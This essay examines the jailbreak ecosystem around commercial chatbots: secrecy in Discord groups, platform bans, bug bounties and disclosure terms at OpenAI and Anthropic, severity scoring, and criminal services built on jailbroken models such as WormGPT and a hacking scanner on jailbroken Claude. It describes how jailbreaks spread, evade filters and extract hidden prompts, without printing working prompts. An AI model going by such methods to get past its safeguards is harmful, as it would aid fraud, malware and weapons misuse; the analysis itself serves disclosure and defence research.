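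The researchers then sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", which were groups of similar prompts, not groups of people. They counted the character changes needed to turn each prompt into every other, linked the prompts that were close enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days, perhaps because people copy and adapt the jailbreaks that work.

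Researchers found that jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One large cluster, which they named "Anarchy" after a word that recurs in its prompts, started on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In Discord comments, they found members explicitly asking each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. They concluded that the delay may have been intentional.

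This conclusion seems right, though it rests on one cluster, and there are other possible explanations, such as few people liking the prompt. The servers also weren't very closed. Joining required an invite link, but the researchers found the servers through a public directory by searching for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 with the most members. If a polite request held up for more than three months in places like that, a small group that vets its members might do considerably better. Researchers who study public directories wouldn't find such a group, so its record is unknown.

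Secrecy gave the members of Anarchy about three extra months before their prompts reached websites, if the average is a fair guide to what would have happened otherwise. It is less clear that they needed the delay. Shen and colleagues also tested jailbreaks on hundreds of forbidden questions, and five got answers to more than 95% of the questions on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, so a very effective jailbreak could remain available for anyone to copy. That doesn't show it worked the whole time, because the main tests used model versions from March 2023.

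OpenAI eventually made GPT-3.5 more resistant to jailbreaks. Between the June version and the one released on 6 November 2023, the average success rate of jailbreaks from the large clusters fell from 67% to 10%. The rate for small clusters fell almost as much, from 61% to 16%. The new version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a known jailbreak, which suggests that it was detecting the jailbreak prompt regardless of the question. Three prompts from small clusters, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time. Three prompts are too few to show that obscurity kept them working, though the result might encourage people who withhold jailbreaks.

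### What role-players hide

Many role-players share their jailbreaks freely, even though they have the clearest reason to keep them private. *Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a firm that studies online communities, describes people who build character chatbots and discuss them on 4chan, Reddit and Discord. Their jailbreaks often come inside presets, ready-made settings that a user loads into a chat program. Presets circulate under their makers' aliases, and some people collect them in public online libraries. Users post logs of their best conversations as trophies, and 4chan threads have held weekly character-making competitions since 2021. This looks much more like the credit and borrowing among people who publish jailbreaks than like secrecy. However, Graphika studied only public material, so it couldn't have found the presets that people keep private.

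Role-players are more careful with access to the models. To connect a chat program to a commercial model, a user needs an API key, a code that charges each request to somebody's account. Some groups run servers they call reverse proxies, which pass members' requests to the model using a shared pool of keys. *The leech guide to LLMs*, a role-player's 2025 guide for beginners, explains that these proxies are "very easy to vandalize by just using the keys up maliciously". Most had become closed communities by then. The writer recalls one that required applicants to grow a mushroom colony over two months to prove they weren't bots. That may be a joke or an exaggeration, but a long, tedious test is a sensible way to keep out vandals and people who would use the keys once and leave.

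Strangers can use up a pool of API keys, because each request costs money and a key may have a spending limit. Using a preset doesn't deplete it, so strangers harm its maker only if they attract a fix. The open libraries of presets suggest that many role-players aren't very worried about fixes, since they would presumably guard presets as carefully as keys if they were.

The comparison also makes the withholders look bad, because many of the keys belong to other people. According to *The leech guide to LLMs*, proxy operators find keys by searching the internet. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig examined prompts sent through a hijacked cloud account and found that about 95% were role-play. It estimated that such abuse could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* later described communities on 4chan and Discord that share access through both public and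 private proxies. Members of a private proxy have to worry about the account's owner as well as the model's developer.

Some members also have reason to hide what they make. The chatbots Graphika studied include thousands that sexualize minors. People who want privacy for an ordinary romance may use the same preset as people hiding sexual material about minors, and a group that never looks at what its members do with a jailbreak protects both.

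### How platform bans push sharing out of sight

Even people willing to share jailbreaks publicly have had fewer places to do so since December 2025, when Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum, which had more than 200,000 followers. WIRED had found users there trading ways to make Google's Gemini alter ordinary photos of women to show them in bikinis. One user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for such an edit, and another supplied it. Reddit removed the request and the fake image after WIRED raised the matter, according to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper.

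A Reddit spokesperson cited the site's rules against intimate images made without consent, but Reddit formally banned the forum under a different rule, "don't break the site", according to WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. That rule usually covers interference with Reddit itself, so its use here gave people whose jailbreaks didn't involve photos of women some reason to think Reddit objected to jailbreaking in general. The technology site PiunikaWeb reported that the forum had over 229,000 members and got no warning.

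X changed its rules at almost the same time. Its *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 16 December, announced new terms that would take effect on 15 January 2026. Pliny noticed that the terms forbade jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls, and PiunikaWeb reported that violators could lose their accounts. For people who publish for credit, this could be more serious than the Reddit ban, because many of them get that credit on X.

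PiunikaWeb also reported that displaced Reddit users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, which no single company can shut down. The report gave no numbers and was written within hours of the ban, so it can't show where most of the 229,000 users ended up. Many had probably only visited to copy a prompt and may have stopped doing so. Those who found a new server were presumably the keener ones.

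Some of this movement had started earlier. The maintainers of *Welcome to the Rat Nest*, a public catalogue of role-play settings, stopped updating it in August 2025 and recommended Discord servers to readers who wanted more help. X is still useful to jailbreakers, though. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence company Open Measures, said that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram, and use X to advertise the work and link to Discord. He acknowledged that the part about X was more an impression than a finding.

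Reddit had a good reason to close the forum, since the woman in the sari hadn't agreed to any of this. Closing it also made it harder for casual visitors to copy the method. But WIRED could report the request only because it was public. In a private Discord channel, neither a journalist nor the server's moderators would have seen it. Developers would have missed it too, though they could read every jailbreak on the old forum without asking permission. A ban on a jailbreak forum therefore reduces the number of people who see each jailbreak, including some who work for the company that could fix it.

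### Leaks and rediscovery

Closed groups often have outsiders in them. Shen and colleagues collected prompts from Discord channels where members had asked each other not to spread them, reported their findings to OpenAI and several other companies, and released a public dataset of 1,405 jailbreaks. The Anarchy prompts had already reached Reddit by then, but even if they hadn't, members could not have stopped the researchers from releasing them. Outsiders also monitor criminal forums. ZeroFox, a security firm, continuously monitors the dark web and Telegram. *Flash Report*, which it published, describes talk of alleged jailbreaks for Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, including a forum post about Fable 5 the day after its release. Many such claims are probably boasts or scams, but a working jailbreak posted there would have been just as visible to the firm.

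Outsiders can also discover a jailbreak on their own, without any leak. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* found that specialists' attempts were not especially intricate, so outsiders have a fair chance of arriving at the same ideas. This evidence is indirect, because the study's specialists were attendees at a hacker conference and users of a site for sharing chats, not members of closed groups. The study also used software to classify conversations by toxicity, so a politely worded jailbreak could have been classified as ordinary chat.

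The general methods are hardly secret. Inie and colleagues have published a catalogue of 35 techniques, according to PsyPost, and 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Show Character Role-Playing" Tactic* is a public notice of a role-play jailbreak that affects several models, with the full text available to 0DIN's customers. A group with its own version of a familiar trick can keep at most the wording secret. Secret wording may get past a filter that looks for known text, but not one that detects the trick.

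A group can also lose a jailbreak because of publicity about a different model. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the security company Mindgard found in July 2026 that a jailbreak that had made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok. A group that had kept the same trick secret for Grok could have lost it because of the publicity about ChatGPT, even if no member had disclosed it.

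When a jailbreak stops working, members usually can't tell whether someone leaked it or a general update disabled it. OpenAI's November 2023 update disabled most of the jailbreaks studied in *Do Anything Now*, whether many people had shared them or only two. A group that lost its jailbreak that week could easily have blamed a leak that never happened and looked for the person responsible.

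## The case for reporting privately: bounties and their conditions

A closed group can also lose its jailbreak when a member, or a stranger who found the same trick, reports it privately to the developer. The group may never learn why the jailbreak stopped working, since outsiders can't see the report. People who report privately think this is the right way to handle an exploit. The company gets time to build a fix before anyone copies the method, and the discoverer may earn money and run less legal risk than someone who posts the prompt on X.

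Bounties also increase the temptation to break ranks in a closed group. The 50 people in the earlier example had $2,500 worth of use to lose. OpenAI now offers 20 times as much, $50,000, for one kind of universal jailbreak, and a member who collected it might not mind being expelled. But few jailbreaks qualify for a large payment, and the payments come with conditions that many discoverers dislike.

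### What a head start is worth

When someone posts a working prompt, attackers can use it straight away, while the developer still has to reproduce the failure, build a fix and check that it doesn't block too much ordinary work. A private report lets the developer do this while few other people know the method.

The Fable 5 case gives some idea of how long that takes. The US government acted on Amazon's report on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic announced its new classifier on 30 June. Nobody could exploit the flaw in the meantime because Anthropic had taken the model offline, but a company can't do that for every jailbreak. If Fable 5 had stayed online and Amazon had posted the prompt, anyone could have used it for those 18 days. Anthropic also said it would begin temporary defences as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and that it was creating a team to monitor its main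 submission channels around the clock.

The head start helps little if attackers already have the method or the company does nothing useful with the report. The researcher who reported the Inception jailbreak to Anthropic says it still worked long after the company had marked it "resolved".

Private reporting also suits people who want to warn the public but worry about what strangers would do with the prompt. One discoverer found a jailbreak that worked on Claude 4 models and on some models from Google and DeepSeek. The discoverer described the results in a public post but gave the technical details only to Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The test put six harmful requests, including one about anthrax and one about scamming elderly people, to each model ten times, and used a language model to score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). Most of the Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.5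 Pro did worst, while OpenAI's models were among the least susceptible.

Readers therefore learned which products were weak without learning how to exploit them, which is much more than they could have learned from a screenshot. They still had to trust the scoring, which the discoverer admitted probably gave too many 4s. The post also got hardly any response, so this approach would not suit anyone who wants an audience like Pliny's.

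### What OpenAI pays for

When OpenAI left jailbreaks out of its first bounty programme in 2023, it argued that safety problems with a model "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", according to *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*. This was partly right, because a bounty works best when the company can fix a fault permanently and pay for it once, and people can often reword a jailbreak to get past a fix.

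In March 2026 OpenAI started a Safety Bug Bounty, which also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) offers rewards for ways to hijack someone's AI agent with hostile text, provided the attack works at least half the time. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, including the bans it imposes for jailbreaking. OpenAI may still reward excluded flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete remedy, which is a milder form of the 2023 argument. It pays nothing for getting a chatbot to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find. *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news summary, puts the top reward at $7,500.

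OpenAI deals with the jailbreaks that worry it most through private campaigns, mainly in biology. The GPT-5.5 round, which opened in April 2026, required entrants to find one prompt that would get the model to answer five questions about dangerous biology from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the round into a permanent programme for its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards and doubled the reward to $50,000.

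Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and need an existing ChatGPT account. These requirements may exclude pseudonymous hobbyists with no employer. Those whom OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, it covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner apparently couldn't even announce the win.

The bounty increase that OpenAI announced in November 2026 applies to its security program, which pays for vulnerabilities in its software and is separate from its bounties for jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that for flaws rated medium or worse, the middle of the pay range is now, on average, over four times what it was, and it doesn't mention jailbreaks. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional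 one can earn $100,000, an amount OpenAI had already announced in *Security on the path to AGI* in 2025. Bonuses for good reports and for loyalty can bring the total to $172,000.

OpenAI can therefore pay more than three times as much for a report of an exceptional software flaw as for a universal jailbreak for biology. The difference probably has more to do with how easily OpenAI can act on the report than with the relative danger.

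### Anthropic and the independent buyer

Anthropic also handles software flaws and jailbreaks separately. In the policy it published in May 2026 for its ordinary bounty, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and asks people to email them to a separate address. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write a phone scam script would probably not qualify, since Anthropic excludes fraud from the scope of its cyber classifiers.

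In its two announcements of this programme, Anthropic invites security researchers to submit what they find but doesn't mention pay, secrecy or duplicate reports. A professional tester might want to settle those points before spending several weeks testing Fable 5.

Anthropic's earlier programmes were more explicit about money. In 2024 the company offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a maximum of $25,000 the following year. Both programmes let participants attack new defences before release. This changes the incentives around launch day, because a tester may find a jailbreak while the company can still address it, leaving one fewer for publishers who have to wait for the release.

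0DIN, the independent bounty programme, accepts a wider range of reports. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writes that it rewards jailbreaks, prompt injections and training data leaks according to their severity and impact. Hall also mentions a community of tens of thousands of researchers, so 0DIN is presumably much easier to join than OpenAI's biology programme. 0DIN tests its whole catalogue on each new model, so a report can stay useful after the model it first broke is retired.

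A buyer like this is especially convenient for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds such a flaw to write to each company separately. For the more widespread of the two jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center notice, that would mean writing to eight services with different rules. Few hobbyists will do that unpaid. But a report to 0DIN is less private than an email to Anthropic, because 0DIN sells access to its reports and the discoverer doesn't choose the customers.

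The rising rewards suggest that companies find universal jailbreaks more worrying, or harder to come by, than they used to. The rewards may still be low for the time involved. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's latest defences without success. Someone who needed that long to win OpenAI's $50,000 would have earned about $29 an hour, and someone who failed might have earned nothing. This is only a rough guide because the models and subjects differ, but people with the right skills could find steadier work.

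### When two people find the same jailbreak

Bounties usually reward whoever reports first. Anthropic's software programme pays for the first report that it can reproduce, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round reserved its main award for the first universal jailbreak. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial wins, but it promised nothing to anyone who found a universal jailbreak later, even though that person would have done the same work as the winner and would still have to keep quiet about it.

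The rule prevents a discoverer from passing the jailbreak to ten friends so they can all collect. It also encourages prompt reporting, which developers want, because anyone who saves a jailbreak for launch day or shares it with a closed group first risks losing the prize to somebody else.

A rule of paying only one bounty per underlying cause is harder to apply to jailbreaks than to software, because two prompts may exploit the same weakness without sharing any words. Under such a rule, a company could treat every jailbreak that uses role-play as a single flaw and pay only one person for all of them.

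Companies are also sometimes already working on a fix. In its May policy, Anthropic warned that it would probably close reports about one type of flaw in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates because it was working on a broader fix. That seems fair for one component of one product, but developers are always working on better classifiers and could say the same about nearly any jailbreak. Discoverers can't see the other reports or the company's plans, so they have to take its word. People who publish don't have this problem, because a timestamp on X shows who was first.

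### The Constitutional Classifiers challenge

Anthropic tried a much more open kind of bounty in February 2025. It had built Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers follow a written list of principles about what Claude may and may not discuss. In testing, Claude had blocked 14% of attacks on its own and over 95% with the classifiers, according to *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system*.

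HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, invited researchers to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February. To pass all eight levels, a participant had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Two days in, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. It says the four winning teams had universal jailbreaks, nearly universal ones, or several that worked in combination. The teams received $55,000 in total. The two advertised prizes came to only $30,000, so Anthropic seems to have paid more than it had to.

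HackerOne sells this kind of testing and naturally presents the challenge as a success for the defence, which Anthropic later strengthened. A sceptic could point out that the defence lasted no more than a week. Both descriptions are fair, because the classifiers stopped nearly everyone, but a determined attacker needs only one of the methods that got through.

The contest was also very cheap for Anthropic, which paid an average of about 18 cents per chat, or $162 per participant. Most participants got nothing. That is normal for a prize contest, and many presumably enjoyed themselves, but it explains why some people asked what else they were getting in return for their prompts.

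Pliny the Liberator was one of them. In the interview with Latent Space, Pliny and John V complained of bugs in the challenge's interface, failures by the judge that decided whether an answer counted, and changing requirements. Pliny also wanted the challenge's data to be open to everyone, and did not compete for the $30,000 in prizes, but the challenge went ahead.

The complaint about the judge applies to bounties in general. The company that owns the target usually also writes the rules and decides who has won, so entrants who distrust it have nobody else to appeal to. An outside referee could help, but would have to read very unpleasant answers.

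Pliny has a good case for releasing most of the data. Participants wrote the prompts, and other developers and academics could have used hundreds of thousands of attempts to test their own defences. But the winning conversations contain working methods for getting past safeguards on weapons of mass destruction, along with some of the model's responses, and Anthropic would have been reckless to post them. Some of the failed attempts would probably work on a model with weaker defences. Anthropic could reasonably have withheld the successes and shared the failures with researchers it had vetted, though Pliny might well have turned that down too.

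### How Anthropic scores a secret

Once a report arrives, the developer has to decide how serious it is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for this, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from level 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to level 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

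The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different hacking tasks it works on. A jailbreak that helps with only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the method into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

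If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. Anthropic can raise the final level if the sum of the scores seems too low, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

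Unlike the other criteria, discoverability depends partly on what the discoverer does. A method that is already public gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

Suppose a security researcher finds a jailbreak that scores a total of six on the first three axes. If the researcher reports it in confidence and Anthropic trusts them, the total stays at six. If the researcher posts it on X, it gets the maximum score for discoverability. Assuming that maximum is four points, as it is for capability gain, the total rises to ten, even though the jailbreak can do exactly the same things.

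The scale is right to rate a method that thousands of people have as a greater present danger than one that two people have. But Anthropic also proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond, so someone who reports a method privately may wait longer for a fix than someone who posts the prompt. People who publish exploits have always said that companies behave this way. If Anthropic also based its payments on severity, as 0DIN does, the private reporter would be paid less. Anthropic could avoid both problems by using the current score only to describe present danger, and setting urgency and pay as if the method were about to leak.

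The draft also leaves unclear how to score a jailbreak that is both secret and easy to find. Anthropic gives the highest score to a method so obvious that it might as well be public, and 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A simple trick in a confidential report fits both descriptions. The higher score is surely right, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop other people from thinking of the same trick.

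Anthropic has its own reasons to prefer the lower score. It wants companies and governments to use the scale to discuss jailbreaks with each other, and it had just lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks over a jailbreak it considered minor. A company in that position would like more of its jailbreaks to be secret and fewer to look severe. Anthropic also decides which reporters to trust.

### The risks of reporting

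Honest testers and criminals type much the same things into a chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges this in its list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes red teaming and bug bounty work. It says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorization, and that it will keep blocking such requests until it can better limit access to people it knows are acting in good faith. Until then, someone looking for a jailbreak to report will leave a record of blocked requests that looks like an attack.

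That trail could get the tester's account banned. A ban is a nuisance for a hobbyist and much worse for someone whose job depends on the account. It may also prevent the tester from earning the bounty later, since applicants to OpenAI's biology programme need an existing ChatGPT account. The people with the most practice at jailbreaking ChatGPT are probably also the most likely to have been banned.

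In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for the research (a technical safe harbour). Without both promises, they argued, terms of service meant to deter misuse also deter people from checking whether the products are safe.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy makes the first promise, with qualifications. The company says it won't pursue legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities according to its rules, but it decides whether they have done so. The safe-harbour clause doesn't mention account suspensions. Because the policy puts jailbreaks outside the programme, a person who emails one to the address it provides can't be sure that the promise applies. HackerOne's record of the policy has a separate entry for whether an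 AI safe harbour protects researchers. That entry is blank, which wouldn't reassure a worried researcher, though it may only mean that nobody had filled it in.

The promise also has conditions. Reporters may not demand payment for disclosing a flaw or threaten to release it irresponsibly, and their disclosures must be unconditional. These terms are meant to keep out extortionists, and it is hard to object to that aim. But they also seem to exclude someone who offers a jailbreak only if the company agrees to open its data, which is far from extortion.

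Even people who report flaws without legal risk may get tired of waiting. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a software report within three business days and to make its best efforts to investigate promptly. It supports researchers' right to publish eventually, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. The CERT Coordination Center went public after 50 days, whether or not the companies had replied. A deadline like that gives a slow company a reason to hurry and lets the discoverer know how long the wait will last.

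Many jailbreaks also have no bounty programme that accepts them. Someone who finds a way to make a chatbot write scams, plan an election disinformation campaign or sexualize a photograph can only email the developer and hope for a response. OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated their bounty money on biology and hacking, where they think the worst outcomes are. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it means most discoverers weigh the pleasure of posting against a private report that pays nothing.

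### What secrecy costs everyone else

The main objection to bounties with secrecy terms is that they limit to one company knowledge that could have been public. Every developer could use the prompts on Jailbreak Chat, but a jailbreak reported under OpenAI's agreement mainly helps OpenAI. If the jailbreak also works on Google's Gemini, the terms of the GPT-5.5 round appear to stop the discoverer from telling Google.

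That last restriction is hard to defend, since Google's engineers are no more likely than OpenAI's to build a biological weapon. Anthropic's software policy is better on this point, since it leaves researchers free to report similar flaws to other companies and commits Anthropic to never trying to prevent them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) went further, calling for standard reports of AI flaws and shared infrastructure that would pass each report to every company it concerned, so that a discoverer could write one report instead of eight.

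Defenders of bounties reply that many paid findings would never have become public. Someone with the training to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate is unlikely to spend weeks attacking a chatbot for fun, and even less likely to post the result. Without bounties that require secrecy, a universal jailbreak for biology would probably go undiscovered or be found by someone with worse intentions. The reply is convincing for those jailbreaks, and few people outside the more radical parts of the jailbreaking community would want the prompts online anyway.

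The reason for keeping prompts secret doesn't justify keeping the results secret too. AISI could announce that it jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, but an entrant in OpenAI's biology round who did it in five hours couldn't tell anyone. The public could learn a lot from how many people tried, how long they took and how many succeeded, and these figures wouldn't help an attacker much. HackerOne released such figures for the Constitutional Classifiers challenge without revealing any prompts. OpenAI could do the same for each model it tests.

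Secrecy terms also affect who takes part. A developer that requires a strict agreement loses the help of people like Pliny and doesn't stop them from publishing. A professional biologist who signs one gives up nothing of interest. The public loses most when people between these extremes sign, because they would have posted a jailbreak for the credit but will keep quiet for $50,000. There may not be many of them yet, since OpenAI chooses who can enter and pays that much only for universal jailbreaks in biology. If companies raise their rewards and admit more people without loosening the terms, there will be more.

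## The case for selling: jailbreaks as a paid service

Someone whose jailbreak wins no bounty may still be able to sell it. Criminals want help writing malware and scam emails, and some would rather pay than learn to get past a chatbot's refusals. Sellers worry about exposure much as closed groups do, because a jailbreak earns money only while it works and rivals don't have it. Their products and pricing are the best guide to their reasoning.

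### Selling answers instead of prompts

The prompt is the simplest thing to sell, but it makes a poor product because a buyer can resell it or post it online. Careful buyers also want proof that it works before they pay, and the most convincing proof would be the prompt itself. *Weaponized AI* (2026), a white paper from the cybersecurity company Group-IB, puts the usual price of jailbreak instructions at about $30, paid once.

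A seller can instead build the jailbreak into a chatbot and charge for access. The customer gets the answers, never sees the method and has to keep paying. If the jailbreak stops working, the seller can replace it. Group-IB describes a template that a vendor sold on a Russian-language forum in October. By December it had reached public defensive rule sets, and the vendor released a new version weeks later. A subscriber would presumably have received the new version, while someone who had bought the October one outright might have had to pay again.

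Sellers also have reason to hide which model they use. Xanthorox, a $300-a-month service, claims to run its own uncensored model on its own machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found strong signs that it sends requests to one or more mainstream models, from companies such as Google, and disguises the source of the answers. If the seller admitted this, Google would know to look for the account, and customers might realize they could jailbreak the same model themselves for much less.

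Security companies disagree about how many services work this way. Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that jailbroken commercial models still dominated the criminal market at the end of 2025, and they found no real homegrown ones. Group-IB says criminals are moving to models they host themselves, and counts at least three active vendors with probably more than 1,000 customers. But it lists "Xantrox", apparently the same service as Xanthorox, among the self-hosted chatbots, so it may have relied on some sellers' own claims. The difference matters because developers can cut off a service that secretly uses their model, but can't see what happens on a criminal's own server.

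### What the early services sold

The most thorough study of this trade, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), covers 2023, when the trade was just starting. It found 14 paid services that offered language models for crime in a search of 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. It also found 198 free chatbots with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people build chatbots on other companies' models.

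All but one of the 198 free chatbots used jailbreak prompts, but the researchers list only three of the 14 paid services as doing so. A fourth, EscapeGPT, probably did too, judging by its network traffic. Four others used models with few or no safeguards, and one, which cost $120 a month, apparently ran on GPT-3.5 with its safeguards in place. The researchers couldn't obtain the other five.

The services cost about $5 to $199 a month, and those built on jailbreaks were often among the cheaper ones. Price was a poor indicator of quality. One jailbreak service cost $90 a month, but only 5% of its answers to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled. For Evil-GPT, which cost $10 and used an older model without a jailbreak, the figure was 57%.

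Customers could often have got the same thing free. Lin and colleagues recovered part of the prompt used by EscapeGPT, which cost $64.98 a month, and it resembled one on Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's public website. They also found that free jailbreaks could produce output very similar to that of paid services. Buyers were therefore paying for convenience, or because they didn't know where to look.

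Hiding the prompt inside a chatbot didn't protect it well either. The researchers tried 55 free chatbots with hidden prompts and got 54 to reveal them. A rival could presumably do the same to a paid service.

The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the researchers' payments and never provided access, and other buyers made similar complaints about the first two. The seller of another service grew suspicious of the researchers' questions and refused to deal with them.

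The jailbreak services lasted surprisingly well. Of the nine services that the researchers obtained, all three that the study lists as using jailbreaks still worked in March 2024, but only one of the other six did. Three of those six had stopped working because OpenAI retired the old models they depended on. Sellers are right that a fix could ruin them, but in this small sample jailbreaks were no more fragile than the alternatives.

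### From a free tutorial to a product

Open Measures found that by 2026 the jailbreak trade used 4chan for discovery, Discord for joint work and Telegram for sales. Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher there, told IT Brew that a "niche community interest" had become an ecosystem with "its own division of labor".

Under this arrangement, the person who sells a jailbreak needn't be the one who discovered it. A hobbyist on Discord may spend an evening improving a jailbreak for fun, and someone else may sell it on Telegram the next day. A closed group therefore has to worry about members who want money as well as those who want attention. It's unclear from the interview how many jailbreaks go through all three stages, and many sellers may just copy what is already public.

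ZeroFox found jailbreaks for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8 for sale on Telegram, but they may not have worked. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes the early jailbreak prompts in circulation as largely unverified and often useless.

An unknown seller has to earn buyers' trust, and Trim, the Russian-speaking actor who built a hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models, did so by publishing. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, reports that Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum on 13 March 2026 and posted a detailed free guide to getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. Trim claimed to depend on these methods for income, but wasn't selling anything yet and wanted to build a reputation first. Another member replied in detail to confirm that the methods worked.

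On 21 June Trim returned with an automated scanner that looks for weaknesses in websites. It combines Claude Opus 4.8 and another company's model with 14 existing scanning tools and produces a report in under ten minutes. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners who could help make money from the scanner.

Trim could publish a guide to jailbreak methods and still sell a finished tool, because most of the forum's members couldn't or wouldn't build one from a tutorial. Trim may also have kept the best methods back. But Anthropic could read the guide too, and a fix could have damaged the product before it existed.

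Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, calls the scanner "commercially deployed". That may be premature, since the report gives no sales figures and the only users it mentions were testers who paid nothing. Still, Trim turned jailbreaks into a product in about three months, which shows how quickly it can be done.

### Whether selling pays better than a bounty

The best earnings figure is for WormGPT, which took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, according to payments Lin and colleagues traced to its two cryptocurrency addresses. The seller then shut it down, blaming media pressure. The sum is substantial for less than two months, but some of it came from people who received nothing. The researchers never got access to WormGPT, so they couldn't confirm that it used a jailbreak.

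A rougher calculation from Group-IB's estimates is that a thousand customers paying $30 to $200 a month would bring in $30,000 to $200,000 a month, shared among at least three vendors and before the cost of running the models. But Group-IB believes these vendors host their own models, and none of these studies gives revenue for a service known to depend on a jailbreak.

OpenAI's $50,000 bounty is large compared with these prices. To match it, a seller would need 1,667 buyers for instructions priced at $30, or about 93 subscribers paying $90 a month for six months. The visible market is small. Group-IB counted 108 posts containing jailbreak prompts or offers to sell them in 2024 and 106 in the first nine months of 2025, though these totals wouldn't include private deals.

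However, few sellers have that choice. OpenAI pays the $50,000 for jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biology, while criminals mostly want help with malware and scams. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking pays nothing. Someone who has found such a jailbreak and doesn't mind helping criminals would earn more from even a few dozen subscribers. 0DIN might also pay for it, and selling to 0DIN is much less likely to end in prosecution.

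### The iPhone precedent

The original jailbreakers, who worked out how to put unapproved apps on iPhones, faced a similar choice between giving their work away and selling it, but they stood to make far more money.

At first, iPhone hackers mostly gave their jailbreaks away. They posted instructions online in 2007, and millions of people used later jailbreaks, according to Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*. A French hacker known as pod2g told iDownloadBlog that the appeal was reaching as many people as possible, and that a paid jailbreak would "implode on its own". When another hacker kept showing off a jailbreak without releasing it, pod2g found this depressing but thought it probably helped the hacker's business.

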